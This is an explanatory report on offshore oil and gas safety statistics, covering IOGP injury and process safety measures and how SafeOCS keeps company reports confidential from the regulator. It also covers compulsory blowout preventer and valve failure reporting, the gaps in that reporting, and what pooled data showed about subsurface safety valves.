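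The rate also covers much more than offshore safety. In 2024, 72% of the hours worked were on land, and a drone strike in the Kurdistan region of Iraq caused four of the deaths. In 2023, assaults and other violence caused eight of the 27 deaths. An offshore operator that wants to compare itself with others has to use the separate offshore figures, which are based on fewer deaths and vary even more.

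### Injuries as a guide to deaths

The total recordable injury rate counts deaths and injuries that keep someone off work for at least a day, restrict someone's duties, or need medical treatment, per million hours worked. (BSEE and the Center for Offshore Safety use 200,000 hours, so a reader must multiply their rates by five before comparing them with IOGP's.) IOGP's rate fell fairly steadily from 1.74 in 2012 to 0.81 in 2024, and it fell another 6% in 2025 while the death rate rose sharply.

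Marine contractors, who run vessels for the offshore industry, also saw their injury rate fall in 2025, from 1.10 to 0.98, while deaths rose from three to seven, according to MarineLink's *Offshore Safety* (2026). Their trade association now warns against judging safety mainly by injury rates.

The two rates diverge partly because injuries and deaths tend to come from different kinds of accidents. In 2024, slips and trips on level ground accounted for 22% of the injuries that kept people off work, while explosions, fires and burns caused 41% of the deaths. IOGP members recorded about 69 injuries for every death in 2022 and 103 in 2023. IOGP concedes that such swings challenge the traditional idea that minor injuries are a warning sign of deaths.

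Companies may also record injuries differently. In each of five recent years in IOGP's draft, Europe's injury rate was at least four times the Middle East's, yet its death rate was lower in four of those years. Differences in the kind of work done in each region could explain some of this, and Europe's death rate is based on very few deaths. Minor injuries are also easier to leave out of records than deaths, so a low injury rate may reflect either safe work or incomplete records.

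### Four tiers of process safety

Injury figures say little about leaks and blowouts, so in 2011 IOGP published Report 456, a guide to measuring process safety. It adapts a standard that API wrote for refineries and chemical plants, and it sorts events and conditions into four tiers. The same pressure vessel on a platform could produce an example of each:

| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
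| 1 | An escape of material with serious consequences | Gas leaks from the vessel and burns a worker, who misses several days of work |
| 2 | A smaller escape, or one with milder consequences | A smaller leak causes a burn that needs treatment, but the worker is back the next day |
| 3 | A challenge to a barrier without a serious escape | Pressure in the vessel passes its safe limit, and an automatic shutdown stops it |
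| 4 | A weakness in how the company runs the facility | The inspection of the shutdown valve is overdue |

The examples, read from the bottom up, show how an accident might develop. The overdue inspection comes first and causes no harm by itself. If the valve has seized, the next rise in pressure may cause a leak. A manager who tracks overdue inspections can therefore act before anything escapes. IOGP's *Process safety* makes the same distinction between "leading" indicators, which help keep barriers strong, and "lagging" ones, which record defects, accidents and their consequences.

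The lower tiers also provide more data. Members reported 188 Tier 1 events and 725 Tier 2 events in 2024, according to a draft IOGP process safety report (2026). A single platform might go years without either kind of event, but it will have inspections to complete every month.

It makes sense to track late inspections, because members most often blamed Tier 1 events on inadequate maintenance, inspection or testing. The most common factor in fatal accidents overall was a worker standing in the path of something that moved or fell, so a company could be very good at preventing those accidents and still have corroded pipes.

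IOGP collects and publishes only the top two tiers. It regards Tiers 3 and 4 as mainly for use within a company or at a single facility. This is reasonable because a safe pressure on one platform may be dangerous on another, so adding up such events across companies would mean little. But some measures can be compared across companies, such as the Center for Offshore Safety's figure for critical maintenance completed on time.

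The published data suggest some progress. Tier 1 events, the most serious leaks, fell from 0.14 per million hours of drilling and production work in 2015 to 0.08 in 2024. About half of the drop in the final year came from an increase in hours, although fewer companies reported. The 2024 count also omits three Tier 1 events that killed people, because the companies reported the deaths to IOGP but did not take part in its process safety data collection. IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026), the process safety volume for 2025, cautions that the data may not represent the whole industry.

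The number of Tier 1 events did not change in 2025, but fewer people died in process safety accidents. Frost warned that the same number of events could easily have killed more.

### Accounts of accidents and near misses

IOGP also publishes what companies write about their accidents. Each fatal incident report describes what happened, what the company recommends, and the causes it chose from a standard list. Companies can also submit "high potential events", near misses that could realistically have killed someone. IOGP asks for a small number that others can learn the most from, so nobody can use them to estimate how often near misses happen.

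These accounts are more useful to a crew than an accident rate, but the company involved decides what caused the accident. One cause it can choose is a failure to report or learn from events. In ten years of fatal accidents, companies chose that cause nine times and "improper position (in the line of fire)" 94 times. Frost, who read all the fatal accident reports for 2025, wrote that the industry had seen accidents like every one of them before. This suggests that companies were failing to learn from past accidents, even though they rarely listed that as a cause.

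The best-known product of the accounts is a set of Life-Saving Rules. IOGP drew them up in 2010 from accidents and near misses reported since 1991, and cut them from 18 to nine in 2018. The nine rules deal with hazards such as driving, working at height and lifting, but none covers how to read a pressure test. Workers are still dying from hazards that IOGP described years ago. Frost reported that 85% of the fatal accidents in 2025 involved a breach of at least one rule. The draft annual report describes its 2023 figure of 76% more cautiously, as the share of accidents that the rules cover and "may have" prevented.

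### From a well to a training course

IOGP used to email safety alerts to anyone who registered. It announced that it has stopped doing this and now forwards any alerts it receives to Toolbox, a free website run by the Energy Institute. It still issues its own lessons from well control incidents, which it gathers from members, and it published one a month from March to July 2024. The July lesson was about gas that entered a well because the cement at the bottom of the pipe had bonded poorly.

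IOGP's *Well control* describes another incident, at a new well that was almost ready to produce. The crew had installed equipment at the bottom, set a seal above it and pressure-tested the seal. They still had to put light oil above a closed valve so that, when production started, the fluid in the well would be too light to hold back the reservoir. The incident resembles Macondo, where a crew also moved to a lighter fluid after a test that it thought the well had passed.

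The operator offered the incident to IOGP, which published it without the company's name and made a four-minute video for crews to watch and discuss. Lessons like this one go to subscribers by email and onto IOGP's public data site, and trainers can then use them. *IOGP Well Control Incident Lesson Sharing*, from IWCF, which certifies drilling crews, matched another lesson to the parts of IWCF's syllabus on testing blowout preventers. Training is probably the surest way to reach drillers who would never browse a database, because they have to take the course anyway.

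Turning incidents into an industry standard takes longer. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA (2023), described a series of incidents around the world in which underground pressure was much higher than engineers had predicted and crews missed the early signs. Regulators began gathering the data in 2017, and IOGP published guidance on predicting these pressures in 2022.

### Why the warnings before Macondo did not get through

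In December 2009, a North Sea well flowed beneath Transocean's Sedco 711, and the blowout preventer worked. IOGP had been collecting data for almost 25 years by then, but an event without injuries would not have changed its death or injury rates. IOGP also had no count of process safety events that could include it, because Report 456 did not exist until 2011. Only 26 companies reported such events for that year.

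Shell, the operator, could have submitted an account of the Sedco 711 incident to IOGP as a high potential event, but it would probably have been published too late to serve as a warning before the Macondo blowout. IOGP now publishes each year's accounts the following June or July, and on that timetable the accounts for 2009 would have appeared about two months after the blowout. A separate alert could have gone out sooner if Shell or Transocean had chosen to write one.

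Transocean also had less reason than Shell to think of IOGP, because the International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC) runs a separate statistics program for drilling contractors. The program has been voluntary since 1962 and also counts injuries and deaths. According to IADC's *Now Available*, it recognizes rigs that go a year without a recordable injury, and their owners can order plaques. This may encourage care, but it also gives crews a reason to classify a recordable injury as first aid. A rig whose well nearly blew out could still qualify if nobody was hurt.

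The well control lessons fill much of this gap, and one from 2021 covered a gas release while a crew was abandoning a well. A company that had an incident like the Sedco 711's today would have an obvious place to report it, but could still keep it to itself. IOGP plans to ask members in 2026 for data on incidents that could have killed or permanently disabled someone. This would add near misses to the annual figures, but only from companies that agree to supply the data.

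## How does SafeOCS keep a company's identity from the regulator?

Companies send their SafeOCS reports to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS), which is in a different department from BSEE, the offshore regulator, and has no power to fine anyone. BSEE pays for SafeOCS but cannot read the reports. Federal law protects the reporting company's identity, and an official who deliberately reveals it can go to prison. By contrast, a company that sends IOGP an account of a near miss relies only on the association's promise to leave out its name.

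The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *About SafeOCS* describes three programs. Two are compulsory and cover failures of certain safety equipment. The third, Industry Safety Data (ISD), is voluntary and covers near misses and other safety events.

BSEE does learn which companies file compulsory reports. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *FAQs*, each new report triggers an automatic email that gives BSEE the date, the company's name and identification number, and a reference number. BSEE can then check that operators are following the rules, but it does not learn what failed. BTS describes no such email for voluntary reports.

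### Why a transportation agency?

The idea came from aviation, where a federal system has taken confidential reports of near misses since the mid-1970s. In 2002 the railroad regulator formed a committee with companies and unions to plan something similar, and a trial began in 2006 with support from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS). BTS then helped Washington's transit authority set up its own system in 2013. BTS's *About the Precursor Safety Data Program* (2025) credits the railroad trial with showing that a workplace used to punishing mistakes can become one where people report them without fear. BTS was judging a system it had helped to run, but it had experience that BSEE lacked.

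The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) signed their agreement in August 2013, according to BSEE's *SafeOCS Confidential Reporting System* (2017), and BSEE reimburses BTS for the work. A 2012 law lets BTS make such agreements with other agencies to collect data. Drilling a well is not obviously transportation, so BTS's *Supporting Statement* (2015), part of its request for White House approval to collect the reports, cited the vessels and pipelines that support offshore production as the connection.

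The National Academies describe SafeOCS as a neutral third party funded by BSEE. The funding gives BSEE some say over whether the system continues, but no right to see the records.

### What the law forbids

The main law is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). Congress passed it in 2002 and replaced it with a revised version in 2019. It applies when a federal agency collects information under a pledge of confidentiality and only for statistical purposes.

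The U.S. Code (2022) defines a statistical purpose as describing, estimating or analyzing the characteristics of groups without identifying the people or organizations in them. BTS may therefore publish how often crews were slow to notice a kick, but it may not tell BSEE which rigs those crews were on. The law bars using identifiable data for regulation, law enforcement, court cases or anything else that affects the rights of a particular company. It also bars releasing that data under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

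Even without a company's name, data are still "identifiable" if someone could reasonably infer the company indirectly, for example from a well's location or an unusual piece of equipment. BTS can release identifiable data for another purpose only if the respondent gives informed consent and the head of the agency approves.

Anyone who works with the data, including an outside expert, must agree in writing to follow these rules. A person who knowingly and willfully discloses protected information commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The offense doesn't cover accidental disclosure, such as an analyst sending a file to the wrong address, and the penalty provision doesn't compensate the company.

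A second law, specific to BTS, protects the copies of reports that companies keep. Under section 6307 of the U.S. Code's *Transportation statistical collection, analysis, and dissemination*, no other federal agency may demand a copy of a report filed with BTS, even from the company's own files. The company's copies are also immune from legal process, including subpoenas, and nobody may use them as evidence without consent.

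BTS's website lists these protections under CIPSEA, but CIPSEA's text does not mention subpoenas or a company's own copies. It mainly restricts what the collecting agency and its agents may do. An agency that copied SafeOCS but had only CIPSEA to rely on could not offer such explicit protection in court.

Section 6307 may also have a weakness. It belongs to a chapter on transportation statistics, and a lawyer seeking a report about a well could argue that the chapter doesn't apply. Most of the judges in Transocean's subpoena case thought that a rig drilling in one place was not transporting anything. CIPSEA has no such limit on subject matter, so if that argument succeeded, BTS would still have to keep its own copy confidential.

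### What stays unprotected

SafeOCS cannot hide an accident from BSEE when the operator must report it to BSEE. The operator may also send the details to BTS, which must keep its copy confidential. But BSEE can use its own copy to investigate and punish the operator, and may have to release it under the Freedom of Information Act. BSEE also supplies its incident records to the voluntary program, so BTS may receive records of the same accident from both the operator and BSEE.

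CIPSEA therefore protects an equipment failure report if the operator sends it to BTS, but not if the operator sends it straight to BSEE. Material that BTS writes for the public, including safety measures that its experts recommend, is also not confidential.

Internal investigations are a harder case. BSEE can ask to see an operator's investigation of a near miss, and BTS encourages companies to attach the same investigations to their voluntary reports. BTS must keep the attached copy confidential, but section 6307 does not address a record that another rule requires the company to produce. A company might claim that its own copy had become immune too, but a court might well be reluctant to agree, since any operator could then withhold its safety records from BSEE by sending them to BTS.

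Under one exception in CIPSEA, an agency may give information to law enforcement to prosecute someone for submitting false statistics, if a law penalizes that. Under another, Congress keeps its power to obtain data for a statistical purpose, which includes checking how an agency does its statistical work. Neither exception would help BSEE punish a company for an honest report.

### From workers to companies

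In 2013, BSEE originally planned for individual workers to report near misses soon after they happened. A worker would spend about 15 minutes on a form. If the worker agreed, an expert would then call to interview them for up to 45 minutes. BTS expected no more than 730 reports a year, or two a day, and thought about 30% of the workers would agree to an interview.

Companies objected to this plan at public meetings in 2014. They said reporting should not burden individual employees, and that it would be more effective for companies to verify the information and then send it. BTS also received written comments from the operator LLOG, the Offshore Operators Committee, and API jointly with its Center for Offshore Safety. One commenter argued that workers should not take part at all because they would not understand what had contributed to an event.

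BTS rejected most of this in 2015. It said its own experts would work out the causes, so workers did not need to. It also thought some people would tell BTS things they would not tell their employer. It warned that a company might send only the events it considered significant and leave out the original reports from its crews. BTS would accept company data too, but would not exclude workers.

Two commenters wanted BTS to notify a facility whenever someone reported a near miss there. BTS answered that this would be illegal without the worker's consent, because the company might identify the worker and retaliate. BSEE could not promise the same secrecy for anonymous reports made through its own channel, because it is subject to freedom-of-information requests.

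While BTS was defending worker reports, BSEE was developing an alternative with the Society of Petroleum Engineers. In April 2016 they held a summit for 62 people from 47 companies and organizations. The participants widened the scope from near misses to any safety event that others could learn from, and wanted to avoid adding another layer of reporting. Nine companies then helped BTS design a pilot, which ended in 2019. Collia and Moreau (2019) described how the pilot worked in *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data*. Collia ran the program at BTS, and Moreau, a former ExxonMobil safety manager, consulted for it. The current program is open to operators, drilling contractors and service companies, and BTS signs an agreement with each company that joins.

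Collecting data from companies brought in far more than a new form for workers was likely to at first. BTS had warned that worker reporting in aviation and rail took several years to catch on. The nine companies supplied 8,631 events from 2014 to 2017 from databases they already kept. A company can also attach an investigation, whereas a worker may know only what happened on one shift.

SafeOCS was conceived to collect near misses, but about 80% of the events in its pilot had consequences, such as an injury, a spill or damage. That left roughly 1,700 without consequences over four years, or a little over 400 a year. BTS had hoped for up to 730 near misses a year from workers. The comparison is loose because the 730 was a forecast for the whole Outer Continental Shelf, while the pilot had nine companies, not all of which sent data for every year. The pilot also left out routine safety observations.

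The promise of confidentiality now protects a company from the regulator, competitors and people who might sue, whereas under the first design it mainly protected a worker from an employer. It does not help a worker whose supervisor has ignored a problem, because the company decides what to send.

The change could mean losing information about events like the Macondo kick of March 2010, which BP never investigated. A verified company record could have given the kick's time and volume, but probably not the reason the crew was slow to notice it. Someone who had been on the rig floor might have been able to explain that in a confidential interview. BTS could have kept both channels, as it proposed in 2015, and used the workers' reports to check what companies were leaving out.

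### One near miss, step by step

Suppose a drilling contractor's crew is slow to notice a kick, then closes the blowout preventer and brings the well under control. Nobody is hurt and nothing spills. BSEE's incident rules normally don't require companies to report such an event, but both the operator and the contractor take part in the voluntary program.

Each company has already signed a memorandum of agreement with BTS that sets out the kinds of events the company will send, the years covered, the data format, and the analysis the company expects in return. BTS expects new data every month or quarter.

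Both companies report the kick through a secure website. They can send a single report or a whole file from their own database without reformatting it. This makes it easier to join SafeOCS, but BTS has to sort out differences in how companies record their data. One company may record a job as "mechanical lifting" while another calls the same work "routine".

BTS staff and independent industry experts next translate each record into a common set of fields. They work through five steps in the pilot's procedure:

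1. They decide whether the event had consequences. The kick did not.
2. They mark its characteristics, in this case process safety. An event can have more than one.
3. They record any injury, damage or pollution.
4. They enter where it happened and what the crew was doing.
5. They add what the investigation found, choosing from 18 causes. Fifteen of these come from the Center for Offshore Safety, and BTS and the companies added leadership, human factors and human performance.

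The kick is now in the database twice, so BTS looks for matching records and combines them. The result can be better than either report alone, because the operator might blame an inattentive crew while the contractor blames a plan that left out what to watch for.

BTS can combine the reports only because it knows which companies were involved. If each company had removed the names before uploading its report, BTS might have counted one kick as two. Collia and Moreau asked companies to state which operator or contractor they had been working with, and to stop blacking out useful details. SafeOCS therefore offers confidentiality rather than anonymity, and companies have to trust BTS with more information than they would put in a one-page bulletin for the Center for Offshore Safety.

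The experts look for patterns once the data are ready. BTS can also set up a review team that includes people from the participating companies. All of them have confidentiality training and sign non-disclosure agreements, but they don't all see the same material. JPT's *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data Program* (2020), also by Collia and Moreau, explained who sees what:

| Who | What they can see of the kick |
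|---|---|
| BTS staff and the independent experts | The full records, as the two companies submitted them |
| The operator and the contractor | Their own records, and the combined industry results |
| Other companies' representatives on the review team | Only the combined results |
| BSEE and the public | Only what BTS publishes |

Before publication, a disclosure review board checks whether a reader could work out which company or person a figure refers to. In the pilot, the review team, which included company representatives, also served as this board. Companies are good judges of which details would identify them, but serving on the board also gave them influence over what the public could read. BTS planned to appoint different members to the two groups after the pilot. Its confidentiality officer makes the final decision on disclosure, and the BTS director approves the report.

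By then the kick may be one event in a chart of process safety incidents during "well work", which includes drilling, repairs and plugging old wells. A driller could learn from the chart that such events are common, but not what this crew overlooked. BTS can publish more detail when it has enough similar events that no single company can be identified.

### What the regulator cannot do

Suppose three operators hire rigs from the same contractor, and each reports that the contractor's crew was slow to notice a kick. BTS has the names and could see the pattern. It could publish a warning about late detection, but it could not tell BSEE which contractor to inspect. A fourth operator about to hire one of the rigs would not find out either.

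BTS could ask for permission to share the information. But CIPSEA counts an organization as a respondent if it provides the information or is the subject of it, so the contractor might have to agree as well as the operators. The contractor, which has the most to lose, could then keep the warning from BSEE by refusing.

In 2014, a commenter asked how long a hazard might go uncorrected. BTS answered that if a report described an imminent danger, it would quickly seek the reporter's consent. If the reporter refused, BTS might still be able to warn the industry in general terms. That could work for a faulty valve used on a hundred platforms, but not for corrosion on a single platform, because any useful warning would identify the platform.

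Company reporting makes this less dangerous in one way, because a company that reports corrosion on its own platform already knows about it. But it also makes a quick warning less likely, because a worker could have reported the corrosion within days, while a company that uploads data every quarter may take months.

The arrangement can be defended because BSEE would not otherwise learn of most of these near misses, and it could not offer the same legal protection if it collected the reports itself. BSEE can still inspect any rig and ask for an operator's investigations, but it cannot use SafeOCS to decide where to look. This defense is weaker for equipment failures, because operators must report those regardless of who collects the reports.

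The secrecy also limits how BSEE can use the data to write rules. BTS tells companies that nobody can use their raw data to develop regulations. BSEE can read the published results like anyone else, but if those results suggest that a test is unreliable, BSEE may have to gather its own evidence before requiring a different one.

### How secure is the promise?

In May 2026, BTS asked the public for advice on its future, seeking comments by 2 July on which of its products were useful and what data were missing (Federal Register, 2026). It named freight, aviation and economics as its traditional strengths, and said it wanted to expand into other aspects of transportation and deliver its existing products more efficiently. The request did not mention SafeOCS or propose any change to the confidentiality laws.

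This poses little threat to reports that companies have already sent. BTS could drop a product, but it could not cancel the pledge under which it collected the data. Congress would have to change the law to let BSEE use those reports for enforcement. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Renewal of a Previously Approved Information Collection*, BTS also announced that it plans to renew its permission to collect voluntary reports, which suggests that it means to continue.

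Companies may be more concerned about wider access for research. Under the 2019 version of CIPSEA, statistical agencies must expand access to confidential data where practicable, while protecting the data from misuse. Researchers and other government bodies can apply for access. In principle BSEE could apply too, but only for statistical work, and it could not use what it learned against a particular company. In March 2026, BTS proposed security requirements for people who receive such access and got no comments, according to its *Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data; Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

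SafeOCS's funding is less secure than its legal protection for confidentiality. The 2015 arrangement made BTS dependent on payments from BSEE, now part of the Marine Minerals Administration. If BSEE's director stopped the payments, BTS would still have to keep the old reports confidential, but it would need other funding to collect new ones.

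## How does compulsory equipment reporting differ from voluntary near-miss reporting?

Operators in US waters must report a blowout preventer valve that fails a test within 30 days, even if the crew replaced it the same day and nobody was in danger. Reporting a near miss, such as a crew noticing a kick late but shutting the well in safely, is voluntary, so SafeOCS gets a report only if a company has joined its near-miss program and sends one. Both kinds of report go to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) under the same confidentiality law.

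| | Equipment failures | Near misses and other safety events |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes, under two federal rules | None; companies choose to join |
| What triggers a report | A part does not meet its specification | An event of a kind the company has agreed to send |
| Who reports | Operators | Operators, drilling contractors and service companies |
| Content | The part, how it failed and why; later, an analysis and any design change | What happened, the consequences, the causes and any investigation the company attaches |
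| Deadline | 30 days for the first notice | Monthly or quarterly, by agreement |
| Who sees the report | BTS and its experts; the manufacturer gets its own notice; BSEE learns who filed, but not what failed | BTS and its experts |
| What the public sees | Monthly dashboards, annual reports and special studies | Combined totals |

Today, an operator that found the faulty wiring or dead battery in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer would have to report it. But if the Macondo well had held, nobody would have had to report that the crew had misread a pressure test, so other companies could have learned of it only through a voluntary report.

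### The two equipment rules

The National Commission recommended that the regulator collect more data on early signs of danger, and BSEE responded with the Well Control Rule, which took effect on 28 July 2016. Its reporting section, 30 CFR 250.730(c), covers the blowout preventer, its controls and the related pipes and valves. A failure is "any condition that prevents the equipment from meeting the functional specification", so a slow drip of hydraulic fluid can count as one.

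The operator may have to send three reports about one failure. The deadlines below come from the 2019 version of the rule, as reprinted in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023):

- **Failure notice:** within 30 days of discovering and identifying the failure, to BTS and the manufacturer.
- **Failure analysis:** the operator must start an investigation within 120 days of the failure and finish it within another 120, then send the results to BTS and the manufacturer. BSEE can grant more time.
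- **Design or procedure change:** within 30 days, if the manufacturer redesigns the equipment or the operator changes its own procedures because of the failure.

Companies had to report equipment failures before they were required to send the reports to BTS. BSEE expanded SafeOCS in October 2016, according to Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*, and 2017 was the first full year in which companies could file these reports confidentially. In 2019 BSEE revised the rule to make clear that the reports had to go to BTS. In 2022 it proposed to collect them itself, saying it would get them sooner, the National Academies reported. Companies would then have lost their confidentiality protection. BTS was still the designated recipient in January 2026, according to SafeOCS's *Latest Updates* (2026).

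The second rule, 30 CFR 250.803, covers six types of valve that shut off the flow from a producing well. The industry calls them safety and pollution prevention equipment. Under this rule, a failure also includes any condition that keeps a valve from serving its purpose. If a valve leaks too much in a test, the operator must report the failure even if a chemical soak fixes the problem. Annual figures for these valves begin with the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Oil and Gas Production Safety System Events 2017 Annual Report*.

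### From a failed test to the yearly total

Suppose a crew is testing a subsea blowout preventer on deck between wells on 1 March. A relief valve, which protects the control system from excessive pressure, leaks hydraulic fluid. A technician replaces the valve, and the preventer passes the test.

The operator must notify BTS and the valve's manufacturer by 31 March. It uses the online form to identify the rig, the well and the failed part, describe the leak, and select a single root cause.

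Under the 2019 deadlines, the operator could wait until 29 June to start an investigation and until 27 October to finish it. If the manufacturer takes the valve apart, finds that a seal has the wrong dimensions, and redesigns it, the operator has 30 days from hearing about the new design to tell BTS.

BTS's experts review the reports and ask the operator about anything unclear, but they do not examine the valve or interview the crew. In the annual report, BTS counts the valve as one subsea failure, an external leak found during testing and attributed to a design problem.

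In practice, the process often stops after the first notice. Operators reported 119 relief valve failures from 2017 to 2023 and replaced the valve in 109 of them, but 108 of the reports contained no further investigation or analysis. A relief valve is cheap, so an operator has little reason to pay for an examination. Without one, a manufacturer may not learn that it has sold a bad batch.

The stated causes are also uncertain. Operators attributed 46% of subsea failures to wear and tear, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics found that they did not always support this with basic facts such as the part's age and expected life. Wear and tear is an easy explanation to give when the part has already been discarded.

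The process worked better for telescopic joints, the sliding sections of pipe that let a floating rig rise and fall with the waves. Reported failures rose from one in 2022 to ten in 2023. In one, a seal less than three months old failed as a drillship changed heading, and 48 barrels of brine spilled into the sea. The manufacturer traced the failure to the design and introduced a seal with a different shape and material. Because operators must notify the manufacturer directly, it can notice a pattern across its customers without waiting for an annual report.

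The industry also has its own database of these failures, RAPID-S53 (the Reliability and Performance Information Database). The International Association of Drilling Contractors and IOGP developed it together and manage it through a joint project, which also advises SafeOCS. The database covers equipment under API Standard 53, the industry standard for well control equipment. The federal rule makes that standard's failure reporting procedures compulsory.

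The two systems overlap, but the federal confidentiality law does not cover what trade associations collect for themselves. RAPID-S53 could include failures outside US waters because both associations have members around the world, whereas every failure in the SafeOCS well control reports happened in the Gulf. Reporting to both systems is a burden, and BTS has been working with the industry to transfer some data automatically.

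### Fewer reports, or fewer failures?

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *2016 SafeOCS Annual Report* counted 821 well control equipment failures, reported by 14 of the 20 operators with active rigs, although the reporting rule was in force for only the last five months of that year. The latest annual report covers 2023.

| Year | Failures reported | Failures per 1,000 BOP days | Operators reporting / active |
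|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (part) | 821 | – | 14 / 20 |
| 2017 | 1,431 | 81.9 | 18 / 28 |
| 2018 | 1,197 | 65.1 | 14 / 30 |
| 2019 | 995 | 54.4 | 13 / 29 |
| 2020 | 664 | 47.2 | 14 / 27 |
| 2021 | 418 | 31.5 | 12 / 21 |
| 2022 | 520 | 32.7 | 14 / 24 |
| 2023 | 337 | 20.6 | 9 / 22 |

A BOP day is a day on which a rig's blowout preventer, or BOP, was in use or undergoing maintenance and testing. A rig with two preventers counts as 1.69 rigs because it has more parts that can fail. For 2023:

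337 ÷ 16,365 × 1,000 ≈ 20.6

The 2023 figure will probably rise, because BTS revises earlier totals when late reports arrive. It first reported 1,129 failures for 2017 and now counts 1,431. The totals for 2020 and 2021 have gone up by 5% and 7%. A revision of that size would still leave 2023 well below every earlier year.

Most of these failures were minor. Crews found 86% of them during maintenance, inspection or testing, before the equipment went into operation, and only two in seven years released more than a barrel of fluid from a well. *SafeOCS, False Root Causes, and Blowout Repeats* (Clark, 2026), a post on a vendor's blog, reports that scheduled checks found a similar share, 82%, of the failures reported from August 2024 to July 2025.

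This makes the totals hard to interpret. A crew that inspects its equipment carefully will find more worn seals than one that doesn't, and an operator that takes the rule seriously will report more of them, so a ranking by reported failures might put the most careful operator last. Two of the larger operators did about the same amount of work from 2017 to 2023 but reported very different numbers of failures. BTS says differences in equipment, procedures or maintenance could explain this, but so could underreporting.

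Differences in reporting may also explain part of the gap between types of rig. Rigs with subsea preventers reported 66 failures per 1,000 BOP days, compared with 12 for rigs whose preventers sit above the water. Subsea systems have many more parts, which explains some of the gap. But they also have full-time engineers to look after them, while a surface preventer is usually one of the rig mechanic's many jobs. Workshops on shore do much of the major maintenance on surface preventers, and BTS thinks operators are less likely to report what those workshops find.

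BTS suggests that the falling subsea rate may reflect better performance, and some evidence supports this. From 2018 to 2023, operators reported 192 failures in which nickel had leached out of the coating on valve seals. Investigators attributed this to the demineralized water that crews used to make hydraulic fluid. These failures peaked at 97 in 2020 and fell to two in 2023, which accounts for almost 30% of the drop in all reported failures between those years. BSEE issued a safety alert in June 2022, after most of the decline, so the alert cannot explain much of it.

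Other figures suggest that reporting has also declined. Failures that crews found while a subsea preventer was out of operation are the easiest to leave unreported, and their rate fell by 82% from 2017 to 2023. The rate of failures during operation fell by 66%. Stack pulls, in which a crew interrupts work on a well to bring the preventer up for repair, are the hardest to leave unreported because they also appear in the operator's weekly report to BSEE. Their rate fell by only about a fifth, from nine in 166 successful deployments to seven in 163.

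The 79% fall in reported subsea failures probably exaggerates the improvement, because these rates might have fallen more evenly if equipment had simply become more reliable. There were too few pulls to prove much, though, and BTS did not look for unreported ones until 2019, so the 2017 figure may be too low. Better maintenance could also reduce minor failures more than serious ones.

### Reports that operators did not send

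The same weekly reports let BTS measure how far operators comply with the well control rule. BTS found 51 stack pulls from 2019 to 2023 that operators had not reported to SafeOCS, about 44% of the 115 pulls listed in its yearly tables for that period. The unreported share was about half for surface preventers and 29% for subsea ones.

Reporting on production valves has a similar problem. BTS used other records, such as violations that inspectors had written up, to estimate that operators failed to report almost 35% of valve failures in 2019 and more than 41% in 2020. The National Academies called these "apparent issues" with non-reporting. Reported valve failures fell from 225 to 101 between those years, and a reader who saw only the totals might have concluded that the valves had become twice as reliable.

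Both estimates are probably too low, because BTS can identify an unreported failure only if someone recorded it elsewhere. A technician who cleans a sticking valve and retests it may leave no record.

A legal duty to report does not ensure complete data, even when the law defines the event and sets a deadline. The companies that do most of the work do seem to report at least some failures. Of the 43 operators active between 2017 and 2023, 20 reported no well control failures, but they accounted for less than 6% of the activity. More of the missing reports may come from operators that report some failures and omit others.

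Some of the missing reports may reflect confusion about what counts as a failure. An engineer who gets a valve working again with a chemical soak may consider that maintenance, but it is a failure under the rule. BTS has recommended a standard definition across the industry and has revised its well control form to make the choices clearer. Confusion is a poor excuse for not reporting a stack pull, however, because the crew has had to stop work to fix the preventer.

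BSEE could look for these gaps without seeing any confidential reports. It already receives the weekly well reports, and an automatic email each time an operator files with SafeOCS. If an operator pulled a preventer for repair and BSEE received no email in the following weeks, BSEE would have good reason to ask why.

Unreported events are harder to detect in the voluntary program. A kick should appear in the operator's regular report on the well, but a dropped wrench that narrowly missed someone may appear only in the company's own database, and the company breaks no rule by not reporting it.

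### What pooled reports revealed about subsurface safety valves

Regulators and manufacturers wanted to know more about surface-controlled subsurface safety valves, a kind of production valve, after two leaks into the sea in 2022. Each valve sits inside a well, at least 100 feet below the seabed. Hydraulic pressure from the surface holds it open, and if the pressure drops, the valve should close and stop the flow of oil and gas.

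The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SCSSV Failures in the US Gulf OCS* (2025), which SafeOCS released in January 2026, covers 354 failures of these valves from 2017 to 2024. The bureau started with operators' reports and, for the years from 2019, added failures it found in permit applications, weekly well reports and inspection records. It also consulted the manufacturers.

Five manufacturers had made dozens of models under different names, which made failures hard to compare. BTS sorted 36 models into six groups by how they worked. An operator might have seen only one or two failures of a particular model, but grouping similar models let BTS look for weaknesses in a whole type of design.

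BTS had enough information to compare 134 failures in the three most common groups:

| Design | Failures | Where most failures occurred | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large piston around the pipe | 16 | Older, low-producing wells | Leaks past the closed valve |
| Small piston | 75 | Wells with the wellhead above water | Leaks past the closed valve |
| Small pistons with nitrogen | 43 | Deep subsea wells | Failure to open or close |

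The most important finding was that nitrogen valves, the usual choice in deepwater subsea wells, were more likely to fail to open or close than to leak when closed, even though most have two control systems in case one fails. Compressed nitrogen helps these valves work at great depth without very high hydraulic pressure. Where operators attributed failures to design, the study linked them to the seals around the pistons, which have to hold back the nitrogen while the parts move. One manufacturer said that was difficult to sustain for more than 20 years.

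A valve that will not close is much worse than one that will not open, which can often still close and so may reduce production without endangering anyone. A failed seal can also let oil into the hydraulic line. Subsea wells commonly release used hydraulic fluid into the sea, so the oil can escape with it, as happened in both of the 2022 leaks. Each of those wells was producing more than 10,000 barrels a day of oil or its equivalent in gas.

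Testing matters because the valves normally stay open, and one that can no longer close may seem to work until someone tests it. The rules require a test every six months. Since 2017, operators have found only five of the reported failures outside routine tests or inspections.

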